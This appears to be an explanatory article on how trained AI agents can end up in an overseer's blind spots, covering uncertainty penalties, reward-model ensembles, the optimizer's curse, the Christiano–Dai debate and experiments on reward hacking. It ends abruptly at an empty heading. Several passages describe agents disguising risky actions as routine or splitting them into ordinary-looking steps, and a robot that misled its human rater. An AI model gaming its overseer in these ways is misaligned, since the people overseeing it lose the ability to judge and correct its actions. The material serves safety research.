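# Agents gaming an overseer's detection of novelty and uncertainty

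## What does an overseer do with an action it does not recognise?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Most current agents run on large language models, and developers often improve them with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a high numerical reward more frequent. The rules of a board game determine the reward, but in open-ended work an overseer has to provide it by scoring the agent's actions. The overseer can be a person, a model or both. It often includes a reward model, which developers train on human judgements to predict how good an output is.

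An overseer will eventually meet an action unlike any it has judged before. One safeguard is to make it cautious about such actions, either by scoring them lower or by referring them to a person. This works only if the overseer recognises that an action is unfamiliar, and the agent's training can favour unfamiliar actions that the overseer fails to recognise as such.

### Scoring an action before its outcome

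Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers by restarting hung processes, installing updates, clearing old logs and moving data between machines. Its overseer is an operations engineer together with a reward model trained on her past decisions. When the agent proposes to clear the logs on a machine with a nearly full disk, the overseer predicts how much this will help over the coming weeks, and the agent receives that prediction as its reward. This is a foresight reward, which equals the overseer's prediction of how much an action will help later and is fixed before the overseer sees any outcome.

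In *MONA*, a proposal to train each action only on its own immediate reward, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) list several ways to build a foresight reward, roughly from safest to least safe. In the most restrictive, the overseer judges whether the action would help it finish the job itself. In the version they expect to suit most cases, the overseer judges how useful the action is if the agent carries on, without looking at what the agent then does. Versions further down the list use simulated or real outcomes. Outcomes can mislead, because an agent rewarded for a quiet alarm dashboard may learn to silence the alarms. A foresight reward gives the agent credit only for actions whose use the overseer can see in advance, so it depends heavily on the overseer's prediction.

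That prediction is weakest for unfamiliar actions. The engineer has approved thousands of log clean-ups and knows what followed. She has never watched anyone rewrite the replication settings (the rules for copying data between machines) of every database at once, so she has to estimate that action's value from her experience with other actions. Learned models have the same problem. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, study agents that learn from a fixed set of records with no further trials. They argue that a model trained on such records becomes less accurate as actions lead further from what the records cover, and that ordinary training may exploit the regions where the model is wrong. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, add that planning with such a model may overestimate rewards in unfamiliar situations. Both papers concern models of how an environment responds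 to actions, so their results apply to an overseer's judgement of usefulness only by analogy. The analogy seems fairly close, since both involve a predictor that was fitted to past cases and has to score an unfamiliar one.

An overseer can also underrate an action it does not recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that top players first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. A human overseer giving foresight rewards would have marked it down. In Go, the rules eventually settle whether such a move was good. Where the reward may be faulty, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a strategy that nobody understands may be a real discovery or a bad plan that the reward misjudges, and people cannot always tell which. Underrating an action can mean losing a good idea, but overrating one does more damage because training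 steers the agent towards high scores.

### Ignorance and chance

Some uncertain predictions need no special caution. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but they can look the word up in a dictionary, while nothing can tell them the result of the flip before the coin lands. Epistemic uncertainty, as with the word, comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. The coin's uncertainty is called aleatoric.

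The server overseer faces both kinds of uncertainty. Long records may show that one update in fifty fails and needs reversing, so the overseer can account for that risk even though it can't predict whether today's update will fail. It doesn't know the odds for the replication change. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that this difference may not matter to someone who has to decide on the spot, but it does matter to someone who can refuse or delay the decision. An overseer usually has those options.

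More data may not reduce uncertainty if it comes from the wrong situation. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a problem in which all the training data come from one situation, the question concerns another, and a hidden fact affects only the second. No amount of data from the first situation reduces the uncertainty, but in the simplest version a single observation from the second removes it. Similarly, the overseer would learn almost nothing about database replication from another million log clean-ups, but it might learn a lot from one trial of replication on a test machine.

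### Marking down and handing over

Write m(a) for the predicted value of an action a, and u(a) for the overseer's estimate of how far that prediction may be wrong. The part of the overseer that produces u is the uncertainty estimator. Pessimistic scoring lowers an action's score in proportion to u:

S(a) = m(a) − k·u(a)

The number k sets how much weight the overseer gives to its uncertainty. At k = 0 it ignores uncertainty, and as k grows, poorly understood actions need a larger predicted benefit to score as well as well-understood ones. Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty of this form from the reward during training. Their method's guarantee assumes that u never understates the model's error, but in their experiments they estimate u with heuristics.

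The other response is to abstain, which means the overseer declines to score or permit the action when u(a) passes a threshold, and usually defers to a person. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a language model that does this when checking factual answers. It accepts its own verdict when confident, searches the web and judges again when unsure, and flags the case for human review if it is still unsure. Kidambi and colleagues combine a threshold with a penalty. Their method divides actions into known and unknown, and an unknown action ends the simulated run with a large penalty.

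Whether a gradual penalty or a threshold is better depends on which failures one most wants to avoid. Yu and colleagues argue for the gradual penalty because it lets an agent take a few risky actions and return to familiar ground. But a high enough predicted value can outweigh the penalty. With k = 1, an action with a predicted value of 40 and an uncertainty of 30 scores 10 and may still be chosen, whereas an uncertainty threshold of 20 sends it to the engineer whatever its predicted value. Either rule can be too strict. Deferral takes up people's time, and *Safety cases for Pessimism* concedes that a pessimistic agent cannot act at all if every action has some plausible bad outcome.

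### What the uncertainty estimate is made of

Both rules need u, which nobody can measure directly. The most common estimate is the disagreement among an ensemble of models trained for the same task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines disagreement in the usual way, as the average squared distance of the models' predictions from their mean, m. The square root of this is the spread, in the same units as m. If three reward models predict −28, 9 and 46 for an action, m is 9 and the spread is about 30. If they predict 8, 9 and 10, m is still 9 but the spread is about 0.8.

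Agreement is weak evidence when the models learned from similar data. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part that all judges share and a part specific to that judge. Averaging reduces only the judge-specific part, which is also the only part that disagreement measures. A shared error can therefore produce high risk with low disagreement, and they prove that it cannot be detected from the judges' scores without an outside check or further assumptions. Young trained ensembles of eight small neural networks on a toy problem built to show how far an ensemble's estimate can be from the truth. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.3681 nats (a unit of information), which no amount of training could change. The ensembles' estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because all eight networks converged on the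 same hedged answer.

A second approach uses a novelty detector to measure how far an action or situation is from the data the overseer trained on. According to Kidambi and colleagues, how well their version works depends on whether there are enough data points close to the case and on the quality of the representation, which is the description of the case that the detector uses. For example, a detector that compared only the names of commands would treat deleting old logs as very similar to deleting customer records.

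The overseer can also state how confident it is, but *DiscoUQ* (2026), a paper on disagreement among language-model agents, notes that language models tend to be overconfident. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested stated confidence in four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken, and averaging over whole runs hid overconfidence that appeared late. The agents were rating their own work, while an overseer rates another agent's, but the result still gives little reason to rely on a model's stated confidence.

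### Three actions and a blind spot

Suppose the server overseer measures value in hours of engineers' work saved and sets k = 1. Action A clears old logs. Action B rewrites the replication settings everywhere to free capacity. It looks clever but breaks the backups, and the repair takes 20 hours. The last row of the table shows B again, with the same consequences, but in a form that the estimator wrongly rates as routine.

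| Action | Predicted value m | Estimated uncertainty u | Score S = m − u | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, familiar | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| B, recognised as unfamiliar | 9 | 30 | −21 | −20 |
| B, taken for routine | 9 | 1 | 8 | −20 |

In the second row the safeguard works. The overseer overrates B by 29 hours, but its uncertainty estimate of 30 covers the error and A wins easily. In the third row the overseer overrates B by the same 29 hours, but its uncertainty estimate is only 1, so B scores 8 and beats A. Abstaining when the uncertainty estimate exceeds 10 does no better, because it sends the second row's version of B to the engineer but lets the third row's version through.

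Making the overseer more cautious by raising k also has drawbacks. A overtakes the routine-looking B only when k exceeds 8, and at k = 10 A itself scores zero, no better than doing nothing. A modest job with m = 3 and u = 0.5 would already score below zero at k = 7. The problem lies in u, and raising k multiplies u without correcting it.

A blind spot is an action, like the one in the third row, for which the overseer's error is large but its estimated uncertainty is small. Uncertainty gaming is an optimized agent's tendency to end up in blind spots, whether or not it intends to. This can happen without intent because training reinforces whatever scores well. If the agent produces the routine-looking B once by accident and earns an 8, it becomes more likely to produce B again.

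Every estimator makes mistakes, and a mistake alone is not gaming. Suppose the estimator misjudges one action in a hundred at random. An agent that ignored the score would choose a misjudged action about once in a hundred times. If an agent instead considers 100 independent candidates and takes the one with the top score, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one of them is misjudged, and a candidate that the overseer overrates without noticing is likely to win. Afrin and Shihab give a bound on this effect for a panel of judges. On average, the winning candidate's score exceeds its true quality by at most a fixed offset plus √(2v log K), where K is the number of candidates and v bounds the spread of the judges' averaged error. The offset doesn't affect the choice, because it raises every candidate's score equally. The other term grows slowly with the number of candidates, and going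 from 10 to 1,000 multiplies it by about 1.7.

Reward hacking is a broader category than uncertainty gaming, which covers only cases where the estimator fails to report the danger. Farquhar and colleagues use the term for high reward earned in a way that the designer would not want if they understood it. A chatbot that learns to flatter its users because flattery earns good ratings is hacking its reward, even if there is no uncertainty estimate. Reward hacking can also occur in the server example. With k = 0.1 and B in its unfamiliar form, B scores 6 and A scores 4.95, so B wins although the estimator reported the danger correctly. The designer gave the warning too little weight and can correct this by raising k.

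An agent can keep u small by giving a risky action the surface features of routine work, if the estimator responds to those features. It can also spread the risk over several steps that each look ordinary, so that u stays small at each step. Even if the agent neither disguises nor splits a risky action, u can be small because the estimator underestimates the uncertainty.

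## Why would training lead an agent to the overseer's blind spots?

The mathematical guarantee for pessimistic scoring depends on the overseer's error staying within its estimated uncertainty, at least for the highest-scoring action. Training tends to select actions for which this condition fails.

### The guarantee and how it breaks

Write V(a) for the true value of an action a. As before, m(a) is the overseer's prediction and u(a) its estimated uncertainty, and with k = 1 the score is m(a) − u(a). Suppose that for every available action

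|m(a) − V(a)| ≤ u(a)

Let a* be the action with the highest score and let a be any alternative. Then

V(a*) ≥ m(a*) − u(a*) ≥ m(a) − u(a) ≥ V(a) − 2u(a)

The first inequality holds because the overseer overrates a* by at most u(a*). The second holds because a* has the highest score, and the third because the overseer underrates a by at most u(a).

The possible loss depends on how well the overseer understands the alternative, not on its uncertainty about the winner, so one decent, well-understood option is enough to make the guarantee useful. In the server example, clearing old logs (action A) is worth 5 hours with an uncertainty of 0.5, so any winner is worth at least 4 hours. If the agent may also do nothing, and the overseer knows that this is worth exactly zero, no winner can do net harm. The bound is much weaker against a poorly understood alternative, because an action with an uncertainty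 of 30 could be up to 60 hours better than the winner and still not be chosen.

Now suppose the condition fails at the winner, and the overseer overrates a* by u(a*) + d. The true value of a* is then m(a*) − u(a*) − d. The other two steps still hold, which gives

V(a*) ≥ V(a) − 2u(a) − d

So the guarantee weakens by d. When the replication change (action B) looks routine, the overseer overrates it by 29 hours and estimates an uncertainty of 1, so d is 28. The floor that A provides falls from 4 hours to −24, slightly below B's true value of −20.

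An unnoticed overestimate of an action does damage only if that action gets the highest score. But overrating an action and underestimating its uncertainty both raise its score, so actions with these errors are more likely than others to score highest. A designer cannot know in advance which action will do so, and therefore must require the condition to hold for every action.

### The same guarantee over many steps

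Yu and colleagues prove a version of this result for agents that take many actions in a row. Their method, MOPO, fits a model to past records and uses it to train a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. They write u(s, a) for the estimated error of the model's prediction when the agent takes action a in situation s. They call the estimator admissible if u(s, a) is at least as large as the actual error for every situation and action.

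Errors can build up over a run, because a wrong prediction at one step puts the agent in the wrong place for the next. Yu and colleagues account for this with an identity in which the gap between a policy's total reward in the model and its total reward in reality equals a sum of one-step errors over the situations the policy visits in the model. Each error is the difference in value between the next situation the model predicts and the real one. An admissible estimator, multiplied by a suitable constant λ, bounds every term in the sum. If λu(s, a) is subtracted from the reward at each step, the penalized total in the model can never exceed the policy's true total.

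Their theorem concerns the policy with the highest penalized total. For any other policy π,

R(learned policy) ≥ R(π) − 2λ·E(π)

Here R is a policy's true total reward and E(π) is the total estimated uncertainty that π accumulates in the model. Both discount later steps. This extends the one-step guarantee from a single action to a whole policy. The model should be fairly accurate along the paths of whatever policy produced the records, so the learned policy should do about as well as that policy, or better. It should also do about as well as any other policy that stays in situations with low uncertainty.

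In practice Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any model in an ensemble predicts, and they say that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". For the same reason they let the user choose λ. The value from the theory can make the penalty severe. With a reward of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, their most general formula gives λ = 99, so an error estimate of 0.01 brings a penalty of 0.99, almost as large as the largest reward for a step. Yu and colleagues add that λ should be larger if u understates the true error. This works when u understates all errors by a similar factor, since doubling λ makes up for a u that is half as large as it should be, but it helps little when u is right almost everywhere and wrong by a factor of 29 at B.

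The penalty helped in experiments. MOPO builds on a method called MBPO, which has no penalty, and it outscored MBPO on 11 of 12 sets of records from simulated robots. In a harder test, the records showed a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the new task was to run at a 30-degree angle. The recorded runs averaged 867, MBPO scored 13.6, and MOPO scored 2,531.

The exception was a hopping robot whose records mixed expert runs with weaker ones. On a scale where an expert scores 100, MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO scored 56.0 and imitation of the records scored 111.9. If the estimator were admissible and uncertainty were low along the recorded runs, MOPO should not have fallen so far behind. The cause may be the estimator, the choice of λ or an optimizer that missed the best policy, so the result is only weak evidence that the assumption can fail in practice.

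Accuracy on average over the records is not enough for an estimator to meet the assumption, because the records cover only where the earlier policy went, and the new policy goes wherever the penalized reward is highest. Suppose u is correct on every recorded step but far too low in one region that the records never reached. It would pass any test on the records, but the penalized reward might still be highest in that region, and training would then push the policy towards it.

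### Small error rates and large searches

Designers usually check an uncertainty estimator for calibration, meaning that errors fall within the estimated range about as often as they should. Suppose the overseer's error stays within u for 999 candidate actions in 1,000, and the remaining one is a blind spot. That would be a very good estimator. If the agent considers N independent candidates, the chance that at least one of them is a blind spot is

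1 − 0.999^N

This comes to 9.5 percent for 100 candidates, 63 percent for 1,000 and 99 percent for 5,000.

The estimator is still worth having. Suppose the overseer badly overrates 50 candidates in 1,000, and the estimator flags 49 of them as uncertain. The table shows the chance that a search includes at least one of these overrated candidates whose score is not lowered.

| Candidates considered | Without an uncertainty penalty | With the penalty |
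|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |
| 5,000 | nearly 100% | 99% |

The penalty removes most of the danger in a small search. With 5,000 candidates, an overseer that uses the penalty is about as exposed as one without it is with 100. An agent's candidates usually resemble one another, so 5,000 real proposals may amount to far fewer independent ones. But a training run can contain very many attempts.

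Once an agent comes across a blind spot, that action usually has an advantage over candidates the overseer judges well. Where the guarantee's condition holds, an action's score, m(a) − u(a), is never more than its true value, V(a). If none of the well-judged candidates is truly worth more than 5 hours, none of them scores above 5, however many there are. A blind spot that the overseer overrates scores its true value plus d, which for the routine-looking B is −20 + 28 = 8. A candidate that the overseer understands well would have to be worth more than 8 hours to beat B. Some blind spots do lose, either because the overseer underrates them or because d is too small to make up for how bad they are.

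Reinforcement then makes the agent choose actions in the blind spot more often. Suppose each round of training raises the odds of choosing B over A by 40 percent, because B scores higher. If the agent starts by choosing B once in 1,000 times, it chooses B about half the time after some 20 rounds and 999 times in 1,000 after some 40. The speed depends on the training method, but B becomes more common either way. A calibration test on the untrained agent's actions would have found a rate of one in 1,000, which is a poor predictor of how often the trained agent chooses B.

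### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

Decision analysts call a milder form of this problem the optimizer's curse. It occurs even when predictions are right on average and nobody is trying to fool the overseer. The option with the highest prediction tends to be worse than predicted, because it came top partly by luck. Suppose 100 jobs are each worth 5 hours, and the overseer's errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 hours. The highest prediction will be about 10 hours on average.

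Pessimistic scoring is a sensible response to the curse, since it lowers the scores of the predictions that chance could have distorted most. But u is also an estimate, so the curse applies to it too. An agent that maximizes m − u favours actions whose value the overseer overestimates and actions whose uncertainty it underestimates. Suppose that all 100 jobs have the same predicted value, that the correct uncertainty for each is 4, and that the estimator's own errors have a standard deviation of 1. The overseer then chooses the job with the lowest uncertainty estimate, about 1.5 on average, which is the job it is most overconfident about.

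Goodhart's law is the broader observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once someone optimizes for it. Researchers commonly distinguish four ways this happens, all of which can apply to an uncertainty estimate. The regressional type is the optimizer's curse, in which selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. In the extremal type, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not outside it. For example, the engineer may have checked her estimator on years of ordinary maintenance, but a long search turns up actions unlike any of it.

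The causal type arises when the measure correlates with the goal but does not cause it. For example, short, standard commands may have been the safest in the past, but shortening a command does not make it safer. The adversarial type requires another party that knows the measure and uses that knowledge to pursue its own aims. A designer can reduce regressional error by averaging or by increasing the penalty. Addressing the extremal and causal types requires data from the actions that the search reaches. The adversarial type may persist even with that data, because the other party can respond to the new measure.

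### Unintended and deliberate gaming

Uncertainty gaming can arise unintentionally when training reinforces whatever scored well, even if the agent has no idea that an overseer exists. Only the adversarial type, which is deliberate, requires the agent to model the overseer, predict which actions it will misjudge, and plan accordingly.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #18* describes a clear case of the unintended kind, although the evaluator was a human with no formal uncertainty estimate. A robot was trained to pick up a ball, with human approval as the reward. It learned to hold its hand between the ball and the viewer, so that it appeared to have grabbed the ball. The robot had no knowledge of the human or of the world outside its task. Approval made the misleading movement more frequent without the robot needing a plan to mislead.

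The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* offers a mechanism for this, comparing training to eating pizza with friends. The taste produces a reward in the brain, which then works out which thoughts and decisions led to it. On this account, reward shapes how an agent thinks without making the agent value reward for its own sake. If that is right, trained agents have less motive to study their overseer than one might fear. This would not prevent unintended gaming, though, because training reinforces a habit that leads into a blind spot just as strongly whatever the agent values.

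Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher writing on the blog Cold Takes, expects powerful models to "play the training game", which means using their understanding of the training process to get high reward. She challenges those who disagree to choose a training procedure that rewards a model for using some capability, predict a particular thing the model will do instead, and show that it does. For example, they could reward a model each time it approaches a red object, predict that it will approach purple objects instead, and show that this happens. She thinks most people would expect such results to be very hard to produce. In her view, anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to know enough to make that kind of prediction.

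The challenge gives reason to doubt confident optimism, but it does not show that models will game the overseer deliberately. The robot earned its reward with a simple habit, and when such a habit works, training creates no pressure to replace it with elaborate reasoning about the overseer. Cotra's argument seems strongest where simple habits stop earning reward, for instance when tasks vary so much that only an agent with a general idea of what the overseer approves of can keep scoring well.

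### Where the optimization comes from

Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, two researchers who have written about training AI under human oversight, debated what this difference means for the overseer. Christiano assumed that a powerful agent may find any flaw in its reward. His first defence was to have the overseer inspect an action before anyone carries it out. He was hopeful that this could work if the overseer was smarter than the agent and could see some of its reasoning. If the agent chose a particular way to attack the overseer, the overseer could then notice the choice and concentrate on that attack.

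Dai objected that this helps only if the agent is the attacker. Suppose the agent's reasoning about something unrelated happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. On Dai's account, the training process found that flaw by favouring whatever reasoning earned a high reward. An overseer who read the reasoning would find no attack in it.

Another participant in the discussion accepted that the problem was real but thought it manageable. They argued that training changes an agent gradually, so an overseer could examine successive versions, catch an exploit while it was still developing and retrain from an earlier point. An overseer that was unsure could demand more transparency, so the danger was that it would become confident and wrong. The participant also expected the training process to be a smaller threat than the agent because it would be much less intelligent. Dai replied that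 an unintelligent process with far more computing power may search harder than the agent does and, given enough time, find every flaw. He also thought future training methods might not remain gradual.

The chance of finding a blind spot depends on how many candidates a search covers, and even a crude search can cover many, which supports Dai's position on the question of intelligence. Gradual change in the agent is a better reason for optimism, but it helps only if some intermediate version looks suspicious to the overseer. An overseer that examines every version with the same uncertainty estimator has the same blind spots each time, and may find nothing wrong at any stage.

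Dai also asked why the overseer could not give a low rating to any action whose rationale it did not understand. Christiano answered that some actions have good results for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that an agent which never took them would be less capable than its competitors. He also questioned whether one can sort actions this way, since any real action has many consequences that the overseer understands and many that it doesn't.

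An overseer sometimes expects an action to help because similar actions have helped before. Christiano thought this kind of reasoning was too important to simply leave out, but he conceded that it lets the same risks into foresight rewards, even when the overseer never uses outcomes to set them. In the server example, B gets its high score because it resembles routine work that went well.

Dai pointed out that people can make this mistake with no agent involved. Someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks might try many defences, find one that happens to stop the detector from reporting attacks, and use it widely. Christiano had already granted something close to this, writing that a person who runs a very powerful search for good actions faces the same danger. Their positions were closer than they first appear, since both thought it dangerous for anyone to search hard for actions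 that a flawed evaluation rates highly.

They disagreed more about how far one could limit the search. Dai was interested in keeping the agent close to a trusted starting behaviour. Christiano thought this might help, but that developers would have to repair the overseer's flaws anyway, because searching many actions for the one with the highest predicted value is too useful to give up. He hoped to make the overseer more secure, but acknowledged that this would leave vulnerabilities that the learning process introduced.

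### How the two kinds would differ in practice

If gaming is unintended, the agent has to find a blind spot by chance before training can reinforce it. The behaviour would probably be rare at first and grow more frequent over many rounds, with weaker forms visible in earlier versions of the agent. Deliberate gaming could appear on the first attempt at a new task, even if it had never been rewarded, because the agent can work out in advance what the overseer will miss.

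Unintended and deliberate gaming should also exploit different blind spots. Unintended gaming favours those that an agent meets often during ordinary exploration. A training run of a million attempts is unlikely to find a blind spot that the agent would meet once in a billion. An agent with a good model of the overseer could still find it through deliberate gaming, because it does not have to search at random. In that case, the figures for independent candidates understate the risk, perhaps greatly.

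Replacing the overseer might show whether an agent is following a reinforced habit or planning around the overseer. Suppose the engineer switches to an estimator with different weaknesses. A habit that training has reinforced will persist until further training removes it, even though it no longer earns reward. An agent that plans around the overseer may change its behaviour as soon as it learns of the switch. If it wrongly believed that the new estimator ignored database commands, it might also start taking risks with databases, which reinforcement alone gives no reason to expect because the agent had never been rewarded for those risks.

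The agent's written reasoning is less conclusive. A passage about what the overseer will fail to notice is evidence of deliberate gaming. Dai's objection would predict no such passage if the gaming is unintended, but the passage could also be missing because the written reasoning leaves out part of what drives the agent's choices.

The harm may also depend on whether the gaming is intended. When it is unintended, a bad action gets chosen only because the overseer misjudges it, and nothing favors actions for the damage they do. An agent with its own aim could choose the misjudged actions that serve that aim. Dai argued that training would weaken such an agent, because a similar agent that cared more about looking good and less about its private aim would score higher. Another participant replied that reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find the highest-scoring agent. Dai did not think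 an agent that cared only about looking good would be safe either, because he expected that much optimization to cause failures in the overseer's evaluation.

Unintended gaming can also become deliberate during training. If actions based on a guess about the overseer score better than others, training reinforces the guessing along with the actions. An agent could begin with habits like the robot's and later acquire a working model of its overseer because that model improves its score. A developer who finds only unintended gaming early in training would therefore have to test for deliberate gaming again later.

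## Do uncertainty penalties hold when a language model is trained against them?

Researchers have tested uncertainty penalties mostly on language models that summarize posts, hold conversations or solve school mathematics. The language model is the policy, each complete response is an action, and the overseer consists of reward models or other language models. No person scores responses during training. Ensembles usually delay the point at which further training makes responses worse, but they often fail to prevent it because their members make some of the same errors, which disagreement between them does not reveal.

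### Turning five scores into one

A reward model usually learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a rater has marked the better one. Training fits the model's scores to the formula

P(raters prefer y₂ to y₁) = σ(r(y₂) − r(y₁))

where r is the score and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, and a difference of 2 gives about 88 percent.

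Because only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt counts, a reward model could add 10 to all its scores for that prompt and fit the data equally well. This is a problem for an ensemble because if one model gives a response 12 and another gives it 2, the standard deviation is 5, even if both place it equally far above every alternative. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) makes the scores of different models comparable by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

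An overseer can then combine the scores in several ways. The table shows three rules applied to invented scores from five reward models.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.0, 2.2, 2.5, 2.8, 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Bad, overrated by four models | −4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3.2 | −4 | −0.4 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

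The mean ranks the bad response in the second row above the sound one, because four high scores outweigh one low score. The minimum and the mean minus the deviation both reverse that order. All three rules rank the bad response in the last row highest, and its scores disagree the least of the three responses.

Taking the mean minus the standard deviation is pessimistic scoring with k = 1. It uses all five scores, whereas the minimum uses only the lowest, which means a single badly fitted model can rule out good responses. But subtracting the deviation also marks a response down when one model gives it an unusually high score. If four models give 2 and the fifth gives 7, the mean is 3 and the deviation is 2, so the response scores 1. It would have scored 2 if the fifth model had also given it 2.

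### Weak and strong search

Best-of-n selection is a fairly weak form of search. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the overseer picks the one with the highest score. The model does not change, so the chosen response is always one it might have written anyway. Reinforcement learning is a stronger form of search because each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have changed.

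Researchers compare best-of-n and reinforcement learning by their KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of responses have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 for 64 responses. Some of the reinforcement learning runs described below reach values near 100, while best-of-n would need more than 10²² responses to reach 50. Since a larger search is more likely to include a blind spot, success with best-of-n is weak evidence that a penalty will work under reinforcement learning.

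Over-optimization is when the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Detecting it requires a separate measure of quality. Many experimenters use a gold model, a larger reward model whose scores they treat as the truth. The gold model can also label the training pairs in place of human raters.

### Conflicting early results

In 2022 Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tried ensembles of language reward models and reported negative results. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, and fine-tuning then adapts it to a task such as scoring responses. Members that differ only in their fine-tuning inherit the same description of the text they score.

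A year later Thomas Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles mitigate reward hacking effectively. They used synthetic labels from a gold model, which make the true quality of any response easy to measure but may also make ensembles look better than they are. The gold model applies one consistent standard, whereas human raters can share habits, such as favouring long answers, that every reward model trained on their judgements may pick up.

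### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgements and tested directly whether pretraining limits an ensemble's diversity. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. The five versions of each size differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay consistent with their source.

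The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out examples. The largest ones identified the preferred Reddit summary 71.4 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points between models. But two models from different pretraining runs chose different best-of-16 responses more than half the time, both for summaries and for conversation. Models from other pretraining runs also gave the chosen response a much lower score than the model that chose it, while models from the same run did not score it as low.

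Reinforcement learning against a single reward model made the 25 models disagree more about how to rank the policy's responses, so their disagreement was informative in this setting. A response that exploits one model's errors will often get a lower score from a model with different errors, and an ensemble can use that difference.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often the best-of-n summary beat an ordinary one, using a reward model larger than any that picked the summaries as the judge. With the largest of the reward models that picked summaries, the best-of-n summary won 85.3 percent of the time for single models, 87.3 percent for five-member ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90 percent for five-member ensembles that differed in pretraining. It lost about a third less often with the ensembles that differed in pretraining than with single models.

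These figures come from ensembles that used the plain mean. Penalizing disagreement made little difference. The minimum and the mean minus the deviation slightly outperformed the mean on Reddit summaries when the reward models were small, but in general the mean performed best or nearly best, and the minimum did worse than the alternatives. Most of the benefit came from averaging out errors specific to individual models.

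Under reinforcement learning, over-optimization was most prominent with single reward models, common with fine-tuning ensembles and rare with pretraining ensembles. With pretraining ensembles, the judge's score fell only when the reward models were the smallest size. However, this judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model not trained on that data, showed more over-optimization. The first judge had probably missed some over-optimized responses because it shared the ensembles' errors.

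Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the trained policies had acquired and that ensembles had not prevented. They found five:

- In conversation, answers in list format made up about 8 percent of the preference data and roughly 50 percent of responses after training.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its post also doubled.
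- Summaries trained for factual consistency became much shorter.
- The same summaries came to leave out numbers, which removes claims that could be wrong and also makes a summary less useful.

They conclude that all members of an ensemble agreed that these habits improved a response, but the evidence for lists is a little weaker. When they trained a separate policy against each member, the share of lists reached about 50 percent for three of the five, as it did for the ensemble. The other two members may have valued lists less, or their policies may have found a different way to score well. Brevity and missing numbers appeared with every member.

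### Why members agree far from the data

Disagreement warns of an error only if the members extrapolate differently, and they may not do so when they have all learned the same trend. The raters of Reddit summaries slightly preferred longer ones. Suppose that each reward model turns this into a straight line, where x is how much longer a summary is than usual:

rᵢ(x) = c + wᵢ·x

The slope wᵢ differs a little between members. If the slopes have mean w and standard deviation s, the ensemble's prediction is c + w·x and its disagreement is s·x. Pessimistic scoring then gives

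S(x) = c + (w − k·s)·x

The penalized score still rises with length, without limit, as long as w is greater than k·s. Suppose the slopes are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so that their mean w is 1 and their standard deviation s is about 0.14. With k = 1, every extra unit of length adds 0.86 to the penalized score. Suppose also that raters like summaries up to two units longer than usual and dislike anything longer. At x = 10, the predicted gain of 10 is then badly wrong, but the disagreement is only 1.4. The designer would have to set k above 7 to stop the policy from writing ever longer summaries, and that would also lower the scores of the slightly longer summaries that raters like.

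In this example, disagreement grows with distance from the data, but in real networks it may grow more slowly or not at all. Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data. For reward models, the decision boundary is where either response could be the better one. Reinforcement learning can move a policy away from that boundary into a region full of blind spots, where all ensemble members make the same mistaken extrapolation.

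Raters slightly preferred longer answers and more copying, and this shared trend in the data explains why both increased. It does not explain the lists, which were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The ensemble members may have rewarded some other quality that lists tend to have, or their bias towards lists may have come from pretraining on text from the same collection. In either case, a designer who checked the preference data for a bias towards lists would not have found one.

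### Training on a penalized reward

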